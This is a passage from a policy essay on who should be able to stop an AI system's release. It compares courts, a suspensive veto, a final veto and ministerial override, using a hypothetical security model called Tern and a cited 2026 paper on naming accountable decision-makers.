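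The lack of a say cannot justify an override by itself. As people who put ownership first would point out, nobody votes on which cars a company may sell, although cars kill strangers. But the lack of a say should still be a condition for an override. If legislators had debated a clear limit and Tern fell within it, the board should publish its objection and let the launch proceed. Some safety advocates would disagree, since a catastrophe is just as bad if people voted for the policy that caused it. In our example, patients had no say in Northmere's choice and only a distant one in the regulator's, through a vague statute. That is enough to justify a delay, but it is a weak basis for a permanent block.

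The harm must be grave because blocking a release does harm too, and the earlier calculation showed how many safe systems even a fairly good reviewer might stop. If a company can end the harm as soon as it appears, close monitoring and compensation are usually better than a veto. Strict advocates of precaution would say that grave harm is enough, whether or not anyone can undo it. Developers object, more persuasively, that delay can also do irreversible harm. If a patient died during the six weeks because attackers hit a hospital through a flaw Tern would have found, the board could not undo that death. This is a good reason to let hospitals use Tern while the public waits.

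Others can distinguish a justified veto from a favour to a competitor only if they can check what triggered it. To address intelligence officials' likely objection that their best evidence is secret, a judge or an inspector with security clearance could examine it privately. The worst danger may also be one that nobody thought to list, so legislators could let the board act on an unlisted danger for a week instead of a month, and require the veto to lapse unless an outsider confirms the evidence within that week.

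The board needs to be independent of the company, which profits from a launch, and of the regulator, whose officials may not want to admit they were wrong to clear a system. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing this by asking who can dismiss the reviewers and who pays their pensions. It acknowledges that reviewers will still depend on AI companies for access, and that many will have worked for one. Some critics would say that the experts who understand these systems cannot be independent of the industry. Others would object to putting unelected experts beyond politicians' control, but this is less of a concern if politicians keep the last word. A board that is not independent can still offer a second opinion, but it should not be able to stop a launch.

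Someone must be able to reverse a reviewer's veto, because reviewers make mistakes and a system that is never released leaves little evidence of whether it was safe. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled unanimously in July that legislatures cannot stop courts from reviewing the legality of decisions they delegate (Schmitz, 2026, *Privative clause struck down; judicial review for ‘legality’ is constitutionally guaranteed*). The case concerned a law that largely shielded the findings of Parliament's ethics commissioner from judicial review (Mach, 2026, *Landmark SCC ruling says Parliament can’t use privative clauses*). Courts could therefore also review the legality of vetoes by a Canadian safety board set up by statute. A lawful veto can still be unwise, so an accountable politician should also be able to lift it.

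Letting a minister reverse the board's vetoes invites lobbying. A company with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake will press the minister hard, and having to publish reasons only partly protects against that. But without this power, nobody could correct the board's mistakes. If legislators do not trust any politician to reverse the board, they should at least make its vetoes expire automatically, with no renewal.

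### When a final veto is defensible

A final veto needs a stronger justification. The legislature should have set the limit itself, precisely enough that the board only applies it and does not have to choose how much danger people should accept. The harm the veto would prevent should also be severe and irreversible.

The clearest case for a final veto would be a developer that wants to publish the weights of a model that has failed a statutory test of whether it helps people build biological weapons. Once people have downloaded the model, no minister can withdraw it, and a 30-day delay would only postpone the danger unless somebody made the model safer in the meantime. A final veto may also be sensible when the government is itself the developer, because a minister who wants the system is badly placed to judge an objection to it. Lifting the veto could then require an act of the legislature.

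Even a final veto should cover only the version the board examined, so the developer can submit a safer one. The limit should expire, perhaps every year, because a block protects nobody once an equally dangerous model is freely available. Tern does not meet the requirements for a final veto, because the legislature set no precise limit, Northmere keeps the weights on its own servers, and a better filter is six weeks away.

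### A name, a date, a number and a tested stop

A legal power to stop a release has little effect if nobody will use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people lose control of AI mainly because organisations leave nobody in a position to say no. They want AI companies, investors and governments to state publicly who can stop a system and who checks the decision from outside. Each statement should name a person, give the date the arrangement took effect, and include a number that somebody else can measure. It should also identify a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened.

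OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would do fairly well on Rosenbacke and colleagues' four requirements, since it has a named chair, its powers rest on a dated agreement, and it has requested two delays. But the public evidence for those delays is the chair's own testimony, so outsiders cannot check how many there were. Meeting the requirements can show that a power exists, but not that its holder uses it well.

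Knowing that the power exists and works is still useful. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. A rehearsal could reveal that a company's staff do not know how to withdraw a model, or are unsure whose order to obey.

A high number of stopped launches may mean that the board is vigilant or that developers are careless. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore give more weight to how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone had to stop a launch. That measure would capture the influence Hamilton expected a veto to have, but a company could inflate it by submitting plans it already expected to revise.

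The paper acknowledges that naming the decision-maker also has a drawback, because people who fear personal blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend. For a safety board, that will often mean blocking the deployment. The paper proposes judging people by how they reached a decision, not by how it turned out. Northmere's chief executive would have to answer the two dissenting evaluators in writing, which would take little time and might expose a weak argument.

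The paper also proposes a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a right to a fast appeal. This resembles the suspensive veto, but it would let unelected people decide whether the stop continues. The independent body, as the paper outlines it, is also poorly suited to that decision. It would have five to seven members, would not evaluate models and could not stop anything. It would judge whether organisations had answered the questions properly.

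At first, a contract with the companies would authorize the stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a company facing an expensive stop might withdraw from the contract. They think the contract should bind companies only once enough of them have signed, and that lasting oversight will need legislation.

The paper supports its design with fifty older practices, from the vetoes of Roman tribunes to the cord that any Toyota worker can pull to stop the assembly line. It describes these as illustrations, not as evidence that the same methods will work for AI. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if companies adopt their advice. Even so, publishing the four items would take a company little effort, and it could reveal an important problem if the company cannot name anyone able to stop a release.

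### Tern under three designs

Suppose Northmere starts building the better filter on day 10, the day it had planned to open Tern to the public. The filter will be ready on day 52. The country could have one of three arrangements.

With courts alone, Tern would almost certainly launch on day 10, since nobody has a strong legal ground for stopping it.

A board with a final veto might delay Tern's launch until the filter was ready. Or it might hesitate to use such a drastic power when four of the six evaluators supported the launch, in which case Tern would launch on day 10.

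A board with a 30-day suspensive veto could act with less hesitation. Northmere could use the time to run a trial with about 90 volunteers in each group. The minister would see the results on day 40 and could renew the veto until day 52 if they showed that Tern helped attackers.

The table assumes that both boards use their vetoes and that the minister follows the trial's result. It also assumes both boards let vetted hospitals and software firms use Tern from day 10, so the comparison covers only the wider public. "Serious help" means that Tern raises a beginner's chance of breaking in from 30 to 50 per cent. The trial would detect an increase of that size about four times in five.

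| | Courts only | Final veto | 30-day suspensive veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the last word | Northmere | The board | The minister |
| Public launch if Tern gives no extra help | Day 10 | Day 52 | Nearly always day 40 |
| Public launch if Tern gives serious help | Day 10 | Day 52 | Usually day 52, sometimes day 40 |
| Average days on public sale without the better filter, if Tern gives serious help | 42 | 0 | 2.4 |

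The choice between courts alone, a suspensive veto and a final veto depends on how much harm a day of exposure to a dangerous Tern does compared with a day's delay for the public. If there is a 30 per cent chance that Tern gives serious help, the suspensive veto delays the launch by about 33 days on average and prevents about 12 days of exposure. It is then better than courts alone if a day of exposure does at least about 3 times as much harm as a day's delay. The final veto is better still only if a day of exposure does more than about 12 times as much harm. If the chance is 10 per cent, the suspensive veto is the best of the three when a day of exposure does between about 8 and 45 times as much harm as a day's delay.

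The suspensive veto does better on these figures because the trial can settle much of the factual dispute within 30 days. If Northmere could not recruit enough volunteers, the minister would know little more on day 40 than the board did on day 10, and would mostly be deciding how much danger people should accept. An elected politician is a better choice to make that decision than a chief executive or a panel of experts, but the delay would have been less useful.

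### If the regulator wants to block Tern

Suppose the regulator sides with the two dissenters and suspends Tern for six weeks, while Northmere still wants to launch. Northmere could challenge the order in court, but a judge would probably uphold it if the regulator had explained it properly. Tern would then launch on day 52.

Adding either board would not change that date, because a veto over releases can only block Tern. A board that agreed with the regulator would therefore have nothing to add. If the board disagreed, it could publish its reasons, and Northmere might persuade the regulator to reconsider.

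Legislators would be making a mistake if they also let the board suspend the regulator's order in a case like Tern's. Patients had at least an indirect say in the regulator's decision, and customers could recover most of what they would lose in six weeks. Suspending the order for 30 days would also put Tern on public sale, and nobody could undo what attackers learned before the order resumed. The suspension could therefore permanently defeat the regulator's attempt to prevent a launch, whereas using the same power against a company only delays its launch.

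Hospitals have a better claim than Northmere does. If the order stopped them from using Tern to repair their own systems, they could ask the regulator, or a court if necessary, to exempt vetted users while the public waited.
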